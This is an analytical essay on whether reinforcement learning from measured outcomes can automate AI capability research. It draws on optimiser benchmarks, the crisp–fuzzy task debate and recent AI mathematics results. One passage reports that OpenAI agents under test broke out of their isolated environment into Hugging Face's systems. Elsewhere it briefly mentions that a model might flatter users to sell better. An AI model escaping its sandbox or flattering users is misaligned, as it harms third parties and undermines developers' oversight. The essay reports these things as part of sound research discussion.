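# Can training on outcome-measured tasks automate machine-learning capability research?

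## Background: capability research and feedback from measured outcomes

Capability research makes AI models able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Some of it involves inventing new training methods, but much of it is more routine, such as collecting data, fixing bugs and making code run faster on a given chip. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the work between the two jobs that drive it at most leading AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and build datasets.

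Most capability research produces results that can be measured, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error or raises its test score. Developers can train AI models to improve these measurements, so some people expect AI to take over most capability research. Others think that deciding which measurements are worth improving is harder than improving them.

### One project, from question to result

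A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and changes the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been a little better. The optimiser is the rule for calculating that change. AdamW, the long-standing default, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while Muon, a newer alternative, works on whole matrices of parameters at once.

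The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 3.28 is about what a model would get if it always split its probability evenly among 27 tokens, including the correct one.

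*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined whether newer optimisers train language models faster than AdamW. Many papers had claimed that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, made up over 95% of the cost of the model DeepSeek V3, so a real twofold gain would save a great deal of money. Yet almost no developer had switched from AdamW, and the team suspected that the comparisons were unfair. They found this question themselves, by knowing the literature and noticing that the claimed gains were hard to reconcile with how few developers had switched, rather than being given it as a task with a score.

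The team compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on four model sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with four different amounts of training data. They mainly counted how many tokens each optimiser needed to reach a given loss. They had to be careful with hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each update to the model. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A paper that tuned its own optimiser carefully but left AdamW on the old recipe could therefore report a twofold speed-up that came entirely from the difference in tuning.

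A fair comparison also needs data that the model has not seen, so researchers split their data into three parts. The optimiser fits the model to the training data. Researchers measure the loss on separate validation data while they are still making choices, such as between two learning rates. Because they keep whichever setting does best on the validation data, the validation score tends to overstate how well the model will do on new data. They therefore keep a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the finished result. Wen and colleagues used the validation loss on C4, a public collection of web text, as their main measure. This loss is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, and they chose it because earlier work had found that it tracks performance on practical tasks. They also ran the models on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a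 scoring rule, used to compare models or methods.

Coding and running the experiments is mostly engineering. The team implemented the optimisers and tuned each one by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping the changes that helped, and repeating until none did. They did this for models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the best settings to the largest size.

Muon and its relatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. The loss curves of two optimisers could also cross late in training, so stopping the runs early to save computing power might have led to choosing the worse one. Another group, working at the same time, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because the other group trained its models on smaller batches of text.

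Researchers again had to choose what to do next, and they chose differently. One option was to improve the method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) presents a modified Muon that keeps a 20–30% advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon's advantage is about 10%. Another was to change how the optimizers were compared. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beats AdamW in every main comparison on equal data, but on language models AdamW is ahead when compared by running time, because Muon's own calculations are slow. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular use. Whether Muon is an improvement therefore depends on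 whether one counts tokens, hours or performance after fine-tuning, and researchers can't determine which of these to count from a loss curve.

The steps of this project are typical. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they described their work mainly as creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, along with communication and reading other people's work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than hypotheses or analysis. They based this on the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's, but people debating automation still distinguish implementation from hypotheses and analysis.

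### Learning from outcomes

A newcomer to the optimiser project could learn from two kinds of feedback. A supervisor might give feedback on a step, such as reading the plan and pointing out that the learning rate needs retuning before the comparison means anything. Or the newcomer might see only the final loss, which is outcome-based feedback because it scores the final result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it.

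Outcome-based feedback is easy to produce when a computer can calculate the score, and it doesn't depend on the supervisor being right about how to do research. But it carries little information, because weeks of decisions yield one number that doesn't show which decision was responsible. Its great advantage is that it can be used even for work that is hard to judge directly. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin acknowledges that judging a research idea in isolation is a "fuzzy" task, meaning one without a clear scoring criterion. But a good idea in capability research should eventually improve benchmark performance, and that improvement can serve as the feedback, even if it arrives rarely.

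Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a model on such feedback. The model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need to see a correct solution, as long as there is a way to recognise one. For a programming task, the procedure can be a set of automatic tests; for the optimiser project, it could be the validation loss that the model's code achieves. For years, reinforcement learning produced systems that were each good at one narrow task. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) argues that this has changed, and that a single recipe now works for software engineering, competition mathematics and even creative writing. This is a large part of why people now ask whether it could work for research.

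A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to write code, run experiments and act on the results. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a simple one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in March 2026. The agent could edit a small language model's training code to improve one metric, with a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

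Karpathy's experiment used a score to guide a search, and the agent was no better at research when it finished than when it started. Reinforcement learning would instead use the score to change the agent's parameters, so that it did better on the next project.

Agents have also run the optimiser project. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model of 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. One of its tracks fixes the model and the data and lets entrants change only the optimiser and related settings. The entrant who reaches a target validation loss in the fewest training steps wins. An AdamW baseline takes 5,625 steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an AI company's account of its own experiment, two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps,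 against a human record of 2,990. For comparison, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students ran dozens of failed experiments before taking 0.6 seconds off the record in another part of the contest.

The agents' mistakes are what one would expect from thin feedback. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, got a poor score and dropped the idea, perhaps wrongly. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The company calls its setup rough and the results a lower bound, which seems fair. But the contest's organisers had already chosen the question, the measure and the rule for telling a real gain from noise, which Wen and colleagues had to choose for themselves.

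### How machine learning came to run on scores

Contests like the speedrun belong to a tradition about forty years old. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), the computational linguist Kenneth Church recalls that evaluation "was not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. An AI boom was under way, and when it collapsed, funders became wary of a field that had promised more than it delivered. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, found a way to restore funding. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, he had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create shared collections of recorded speech, and judged the programme by how well the funded systems recognised the speech. One of the first collections was TIMIT, which had 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, already split into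 training and test data.

This arrangement became known as the common task method, or common task framework. Everyone works on the same task with the same training data, and a rule fixed in advance scores the results on held-out test data. Wayne wanted to make the research hard to fake. According to Church, the method also sped up the work, as researchers who had objected to a test twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

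The method spread well beyond speech. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing datasets that let researchers compare their results on the same problems. Yann LeCun kept a leaderboard, a public ranking by score, for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In early 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. The Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, drew 44,014 submissions between 2006 and 2009. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. According to *Datasets*, it used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half only to determine the winner, the same precaution as splitting validation data from test data.

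*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls competition on leaderboards the main way machine learning has advanced. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers train and test current models, notes that developers also use benchmark scores within a project to choose the mix of training data, the hyperparameters and the version of the model to release. The field thus has many automatic scores, which people built so that funders and rivals could judge results without relying on a researcher's word. Because the scores don't depend on anyone's word, they can also serve as training signals for an AI. Benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026, which leaves little room to tell better models from worse.

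### The claim, the counterclaim and what hangs on them

The claim is that feedback from measured outcomes is enough to automate most capability research, because whatever makes models better will eventually raise some score, and AI systems are getting very good at raising scores. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) adds that the field advances mostly by scaling things up, fixing what breaks and running variations on known experiments, so rare flashes of insight matter less than one might think.

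The counterclaim is that a score helps only after someone has decided what to measure, which no score can determine. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to progress quickly on narrow, checkable goals such as efficiency, but don't think this will add up to explosive progress. In their test, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected the results of both attempts, partly because the agents showed poor judgement about which directions to pursue.

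Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much of the time in capability research goes to work with a usable score. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If work with a usable score takes up half of the time and AI does it a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If the share is 90%, research goes about nine times as fast. If the share is close to 100%, the limit nearly disappears, and each generation of models can speed up the making of the next. Clark, reasoning along these lines, put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

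Toner and colleagues describe a further possibility, the "expanding pie". As AI takes over some research tasks, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so research may move very fast and still need humans in central roles. The workshop's participants also found that evidence from the early stages of automation does little to settle which outcome to expect. Someone who expects an explosion sees each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest, while a sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and score.

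## What makes a research task crisp or fuzzy

How much of capability research can rely on scores depends partly on which tasks count as having a score. People in this debate usually divide tasks into "crisp" and "fuzzy" ones. The terms come from a related debate about whether AI can automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Participants in that debate mostly treat capability research as the easier case to automate.

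### The definitions in use

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the fullest definition of crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They credit the distinction to a 2024 post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. In a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies. Most tasks lie between the two.

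Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish fuzzy tasks by how well people can supervise them. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy because it is hard to write down what makes something look like a bus, but people recognise buses so reliably that a model can learn from their answers. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually forced physicists to give up the idea.

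Physicists largely agreed, wrongly, that the aether existed, which is also a reason not to use expert agreement as the test of crispness. A simpler test is whether a clear criterion can score a task's result without expert judgement. The task is crisp if such a criterion exists and fuzzy if evaluation has to depend on people who may be wrong.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, uses the word "fuzzy" without defining it. He comes closest when he describes applying research taste (the judgement about what to work on and what results mean) as a task "we don't know how to evaluate reliably". This concerns him because developers struggle to train a model on work they can't grade. He reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have known answers for don't benefit from reasoning, so their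 techniques had nothing to improve.

*Benchmarking real work*, an essay on how to test models on such tasks, defines a task as fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. This definition is broader, but it separates two causes of fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or people may struggle to tell whether a clear goal has been reached.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts domains of research by how people evaluate the work. In "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a metric, such as the loss on internet text, improved. In "normal science", which includes physics and biology, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith credits this to constant contact with experiments and to mathematics that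 others can check. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith thinks capability research is partly number-go-up and partly normal science, which involves generating hypotheses, interpreting data and choosing between experiments. He says this is only an impression, as he isn't a capability researcher. The optimiser project fits it well, though, because it involved both lowering a loss and ordinary scientific criticism of other people's comparisons.

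Unlike the crisp–fuzzy distinction, Carlsmith's middle category explains how a field that depends on fuzzy judgements can still make steady progress. Later experiments expose the bad judgements. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but they think alignment is an exception because an error there might lead to catastrophe before anyone finds it.

### Difficulty, cost, delay, rarity and danger

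*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares hard-to-verify tasks to birds that aren't ravens, a group too varied to be a useful category. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists what makes a task suitable for training. Everyone should agree on what a good solution is, and a check should take seconds, work on many solutions at once, track their quality closely and rank them by how good they are. Only some of these conditions concern whether a clear criterion exists, and the rest concern how easy, fast and informative the checking is.

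A task can be hard without being fuzzy. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Wei's research example, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, is also hard but crisp. Google's AlphaEvolve works on this sort of problem by proposing many solutions and testing each. Easy tasks can also be fuzzy, such as recognising a bus.

The cost of checking an answer is also separate from whether the answer is fuzzy. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but the answer isn't fuzzy. Writing an answer key or a good set of software tests in advance can make checking cheaper. If a human expert has to grade each attempt, the cost quickly limits the number of attempts. *Benchmarking real work* suggests that all the grading for a task should cost about as much as having a person do the task once. If each grade costs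 5% of that, the budget covers about 20 attempts, which may be enough to compare a few models but is very few for reinforcement learning. A commenter on the essay about nine kinds of task expects AI to automate expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than other hard-to-verify ones. This seems plausible because a developer can solve the problem by spending more money.

Tasks are harder to classify as crisp or fuzzy when their results take a long time to arrive. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The result may be clear, but it comes too late for someone who has to choose a diet today. Carlsmith counts forecasting as conceptual research for this reason, even though forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Similarly, an AI company has to use judgement and smaller experiments to choose a design for a training run that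 will take months, even though the loss at the end will be crisp.

A task can also look fuzzy because success is so rare. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, released over about three years, could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two programs, one of them lying, argue about which digit an image shows. They take turns revealing pixels to a small neural network, which judges between them after seeing six. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so on a pass-or-fail test the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements each attempt met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later attempts came very close, including one that failed because a missing minus sign made the two opponents cooperate.

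The author argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to verify, because the attempts were all too poor for a check to tell them apart. Some research tasks may look fuzzy today for the same reason. However, this is a single task with three attempts per model, and a published paper had already defined what counted as a correct result. New research ideas have no such reference.

Finally, a check can be dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but they may die if it fails, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict how it works in people. Griffin thinks capability research has good options between these extremes, because a developer can gradually move to more direct tests as the financial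 and legal risks increase. Griffin claims only that the feedback is fairly safe, since the resulting AI could still be dangerous. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

It seems clearer to distinguish fuzzy tasks from tasks that lack safe feedback, although Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Whether an AI system has seized control of the world is a very clear criterion, but testing it directly is too dangerous. Capability researchers face a milder version of this problem, since their direct tests are too expensive rather than too dangerous. They try a new optimiser on small models because full-size runs cost so much, and the small-model results can mislead them, as Muon's shrinking advantage showed.

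### Hard cases

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most AI training. Speeding up a kernel is one of the crispest research tasks. The score is the running time, which can take only seconds to measure, and it counts only if the output matches that of a trusted version. Someone has to decide which matrix sizes to time and how much rounding error to allow, but after that no expert needs to look at the result.

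Lowering a model's loss with a fixed amount of computation is also a crisp task, although every attempt requires a training run. The same work can be fuzzy when the goal is a better model, because a lower loss may not mean the model is better, as the conflicting verdicts on Muon showed.

A similar disagreement came up under Leike's post, which lists areas of alignment research that his field has made measurable. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. Researchers score the training by the share of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. A commenter agreed that this number can be calculated but objected that it doesn't capture the hard problem researchers are trying to study.

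Judging whether a research idea is good is fuzzy in a different way, because the question has several meanings. It can mean "will this change lower the loss of this model by 1%?", which is a forecast that an experiment can settle. It can also mean "is this worth a year of someone's time?", which depends on what else that person could do and what the idea might lead to. Even the forecast is hard to score fairly, because good ideas can fail through poor execution, as some may have done in the speedrun. Griffin proposes looking at the eventual effect on benchmark scores.

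When researchers choose which ability to test next, even the goal is unclear. No existing score can settle the choice, because they are deciding what to score. Making the new test takes more judgement, as *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes. The team wrote the instructions with domain experts, and early versions often included the scientist's own choice of algorithm, which tied the agents to one method. When the instructions were too loose, agents produced answers that differed from the reference solution for arguably valid reasons. The team had to revise both the instructions and the scoring rules after seeing the results. People had to make many fuzzy decisions to produce a task that may look crisp to the agent.

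The last case is Griffin's own example, writing a good company culture document. It is hard to say what makes one good, but Griffin points out that one could measure its effect on profit. Profit would contain very little information about the document, though. Suppose a better document raised profit by 1%, while other causes made profit vary by 10% (one standard deviation) between otherwise similar companies. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 2 × (2 × 10 ÷ 1)² = 800 companies with the better document and another 800 without it. By contrast, if a kernel is 5% faster and the timing noise is 1%, a single run of each version is usually enough. A downstream measure therefore helps only if it changes strongly enough with the quality of the work being judged. Carlsmith makes a related point about business strategies, which also take a long time to play out and provide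 few examples to learn from.

### Fuzzy choices inside crisp tasks

Long tasks usually mix crisp and fuzzy parts. A commenter on Leike's post gives the example of a model writing a new codebase, which has to decide how to make the code readable, which results to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. The commenter argues that every long crisp task is full of such choices, so one can't separate the fuzzy part of research and check it on its own, and checking everything would take too much work. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red-teaming, in which one AI searches for bad behaviour in another. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens, even though the task looks crisp.

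Leike replied that there are many fuzzy choices, but that most arguably don't matter much. He also expects a period in which humans still evaluate the important results and can correct the models' shared mistakes through better instructions. But he called poor performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research. In the post itself, he says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

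Leike is probably right about most of the choices, since few experiments depend on how someone organised the code. But some choices that look just as routine beforehand matter a great deal, such as whether to retune AdamW's learning rate before comparing it with a rival optimiser. The share of time such decisions take is also a poor guide to their importance. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that more important tasks are often harder to judge, citing senior managers' decisions as an example. If research is similar, the few choices that matter most may get the least feedback.

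Capability research has some protection here, because a choice that makes the model worse may show up in the final score. A badly chosen plot won't show up there, but it may lead the researchers to try the wrong thing next.

The table applies these distinctions to a project like the optimiser comparison. The times are rough and assume small models.

| Step | Number that judges it | How directly | How soon |
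|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Running time, if the output is correct | Directly | Seconds to minutes |
| Writing the training code | Share of automatic tests passed, then the loss | Directly for errors that the tests catch | Minutes to hours |
| Tuning hyperparameters | Validation loss | Directly, for that model and dataset | Hours to days, after each run |
| Proposing a new method | Loss or benchmark score of the resulting model | Partly, because poor tuning can hide a good idea | Days to weeks, longer for large models |
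| Interpreting the results | Accuracy of the predictions that follow from the interpretation | Indirectly, through further experiments | Weeks to months |
| Designing a fair comparison | Size of the gain when other teams repeat the work | Indirectly, and only if someone repeats it | Months to years |
| Choosing the question | Later gains in cost or performance that build on the answer | Very indirectly, because many other things affect them | Years, if ever |
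| Choosing what to measure | No agreed number | Only through further judgements about what matters | No fixed time |

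## The argument that measured outcomes are enough

Nobody has a good number for whether a research question was worth asking, which looks like bad news for anyone who hopes to train a model to do research. People who expect automation reply that such a choice doesn't need its own number. It affects the results of the whole project, and developers can measure those. The full argument has five premises:

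1. When AI models become more capable, some measured outcome improves.
2. The fuzzy choices in a research project eventually affect such outcomes, so they don't need scores of their own.
3. Developers can collect this feedback again and again without causing a catastrophe.
4. Training and search can turn the feedback into better research.
5. What works on small, cheap tasks carries over to work on the largest models.

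If all five are true, a developer could have models work on many research projects, reward whatever raises the final scores, and get a system that makes good decisions without anyone grading those decisions.

### Who holds this view, and how strongly

Different people supply different parts of the argument. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin defends the first three premises but says only that such feedback seems likely.

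Wei makes a bolder claim about training in his 2025 "verifier's rule", which some versions of his post call a law. He argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He reasons that anyone who can check solutions can also set up reinforcement learning, and that a fast, accurate check lets the model learn a lot quickly. He expects AI to end up much stronger on tasks that people can verify than on other tasks.

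Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these were easy to verify. But he also points out that a benchmark without a quick, reliable check would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, and can't show how much worse AI does on them. His rule also covers less research than it first seems to, because one of its conditions is a check that takes seconds, and testing a new training method takes hours or weeks. By his own standard, research on large models should be one of the harder things to train AI to do, even when the final score is clear.

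Andrej Karpathy argues that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever objective metrics exist, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He reached this conclusion after spending months tuning the training of a GPT-2 model (a small language model of a 2019 design) by hand, then letting an agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had overlooked, some of which affect each other and so are easy for a person to miss. He also thinks researchers at the big AI companies trust their intuition too much. But he says AI is worse at anything that "feels softer", and he doesn't expect the gains in coding to carry over smoothly to less measurable work.

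Karpathy had already described in November 2025 which tasks suit this kind of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model has to be able to restart the task, make many attempts and get a reward for each. Training a small language model meets all these conditions, but training a frontier model doesn't, because even a rich company can afford only a few attempts.

### Revenue as the outermost measure

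The argument's premise is that gains in capability show up in measured outcomes, which may seem obvious because a model that can do more should do better on some test. Griffin suggests that the difference between capability and alignment is roughly the difference between getting what you can measure and getting what you want. If "capability" means whatever developers can measure, the premise is true by definition, but the argument then covers only the progress that developers measure, which may not be all the progress they care about.

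The premise can fail in the ordinary sense of "capable", because a score can rise without the model getting better at anything useful. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research suggested that even if every benchmark misleads, a company can still judge progress by its revenue from AI, and later perhaps by the world's production of chips and electricity. Alignment research has no such measure. Carlsmith agreed that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

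Revenue would make a poor training signal, though, because too many other things affect it, as with profit in the culture document example. A company also releases only a few major models a year, and each combines a huge number of research decisions. A model that flatters its users might sell better without being more capable, and a very capable model earns nothing from customers until the company releases it.

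Revenue seems more useful as a check on other measures. If a company's benchmark scores rise for a year while its customers leave for a rival, the company has good reason to think the benchmarks are missing something, but it still has to work out what.

### Sparse rewards and months of work

Fuzzy choices plausibly do affect the score eventually, but the effect can take a long time to appear. It also gets harder to work out which choices deserve credit for the final score (the credit assignment problem) as projects get longer.

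Learning which choices improve the final score is much harder when each project takes months. Suppose a project involves 100 choices, each right choice raises the score by the same small amount, and a model gets each one right half the time. Detecting the effect of one choice at two standard errors, given the variation caused by the other 99, takes about 4 × 99 ≈ 400 finished projects. If each project takes five minutes, one machine can finish 400 in a day and a half. If each takes three months, finishing 400 would take a century in sequence or an enormous budget in parallel. The same 400 projects would also provide evidence about the other 99 choices, but random noise in the score and choices that matter only in combination would increase the number of projects needed.

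A programming project that takes months may end in something testable, but a model that sees only the final result gets no more feedback along the way than it would while writing a book. This weakens the case that long projects with a clear result are easy to automate.

One reply is that capability research offers plenty of partial scores, such as automatic tests and the losses of small pilot runs. Models also don't start by guessing at random, as they do in the calculation. Their earlier training included a great deal of research, so further training only has to improve their judgement. Griffin thinks sparse rewards affect alignment and capability research about equally. That supports Griffin's comparison between the two fields, but it doesn't make long capability projects easier to learn from.

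Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a problem that more projects wouldn't solve. People can usually check an AI's claim that a piece of research is missing an important idea, but if the AI reports that nothing is missing, they have nothing to check. Final scores have the same weakness because they compare only the ideas that somebody tried, and a score doesn't drop when everybody overlooks a better one.

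Carlsmith replied that getting good suggestions out of an AI is a similar problem in other fields. For example, one could ask an AI for a new model architecture and test whether it makes training more efficient. This seems a good answer for capability research. A company that overlooks an idea will progress more slowly than it could have, but it can still keep every improvement it finds.

### Repeating the feedback safely

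Trial and error works only if the errors are survivable, and in capability research they usually have been. When a training run fails, the developer loses money and tries again. Griffin thinks that even with the most direct and risky kinds of test, an irresponsible company could probably get answers to several yes-or-no questions.

However, agents can do harm while a developer is still testing them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Griffin's distinction between safe feedback and a safe AI gets harder to maintain as agents become more capable, because a developer has to let an agent act to score it.

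OpenAI recovered from the incident quickly enough to begin training another frontier model on 28 August. So the premise has held so far, in that developers have been able to continue after their failures. But a clear score does not make an irreversible failure less likely.

### Whether pass-or-fail feedback can produce new ideas

Karpathy's agent found better settings for an existing method. A sceptic could accept that training and search are good at this and still doubt that they can invent anything. Mathematics is a useful test case because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can check one written in a language such as Lean.

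In May 2026, the evidence was mixed. An OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

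The evidence for invention became much stronger on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. Roughly, the conjecture holds that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes the messages she sent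 him after seeing OpenAI's proof.

Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing an answer that lets a test detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a strange recursive construction, and that it was neither of the two codes she would have compared it to. Inventing such a code is hard to describe as tuning, though she still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural one. Another result settled a question in quantum computing that Aaronson helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most of his colleagues expected. These cases lend some support to Karpathy's suspicion of expert intuition.

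Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She found that it included irrelevant citations and that its important claims were scattered throughout. One would expect this from a model trained mainly on whether its proofs were correct, since such training doesn't reward clarity. But the writing alone doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

The company has disclosed little about that. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that the model solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. The methods behind earlier models offer some clues. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level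 Math*, OpenAI's team used general-purpose reinforcement learning and gave the model more time to think, rather than relying on specialised mathematical tools. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that Google also used reinforcement learning, with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. By December 2025, in another passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a major new stage of language-model training. This method rewards attempts that pass an automatic check.

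Outcome-based training therefore very likely played a large part in the October results. But OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the model's inventiveness came from this training rather than from pretraining, or how often the reward was a simple pass or fail. The 2025 team described its methods as a way to handle tasks that are hard to verify, which suggests it used more than answer keys.

Massive search doesn't seem to explain most of the results. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took more than 10,000 agents 88 hours. But a single agent produced nearly every October result, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT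 Pro. The trained model must therefore already have had much of the ability to find new constructions.

The prompt gave the model problems that people had posed and told it to solve each one, even if it was open. Nobody asked it for interesting new questions, so the release is weak evidence about whether it could have found any. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that Astra, another of the company's models, wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Zvi wrote in October that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures, but he expected this to change before long. A model does practise posing questions on a small scale when it decides which intermediate steps of a long proof are worth proving.

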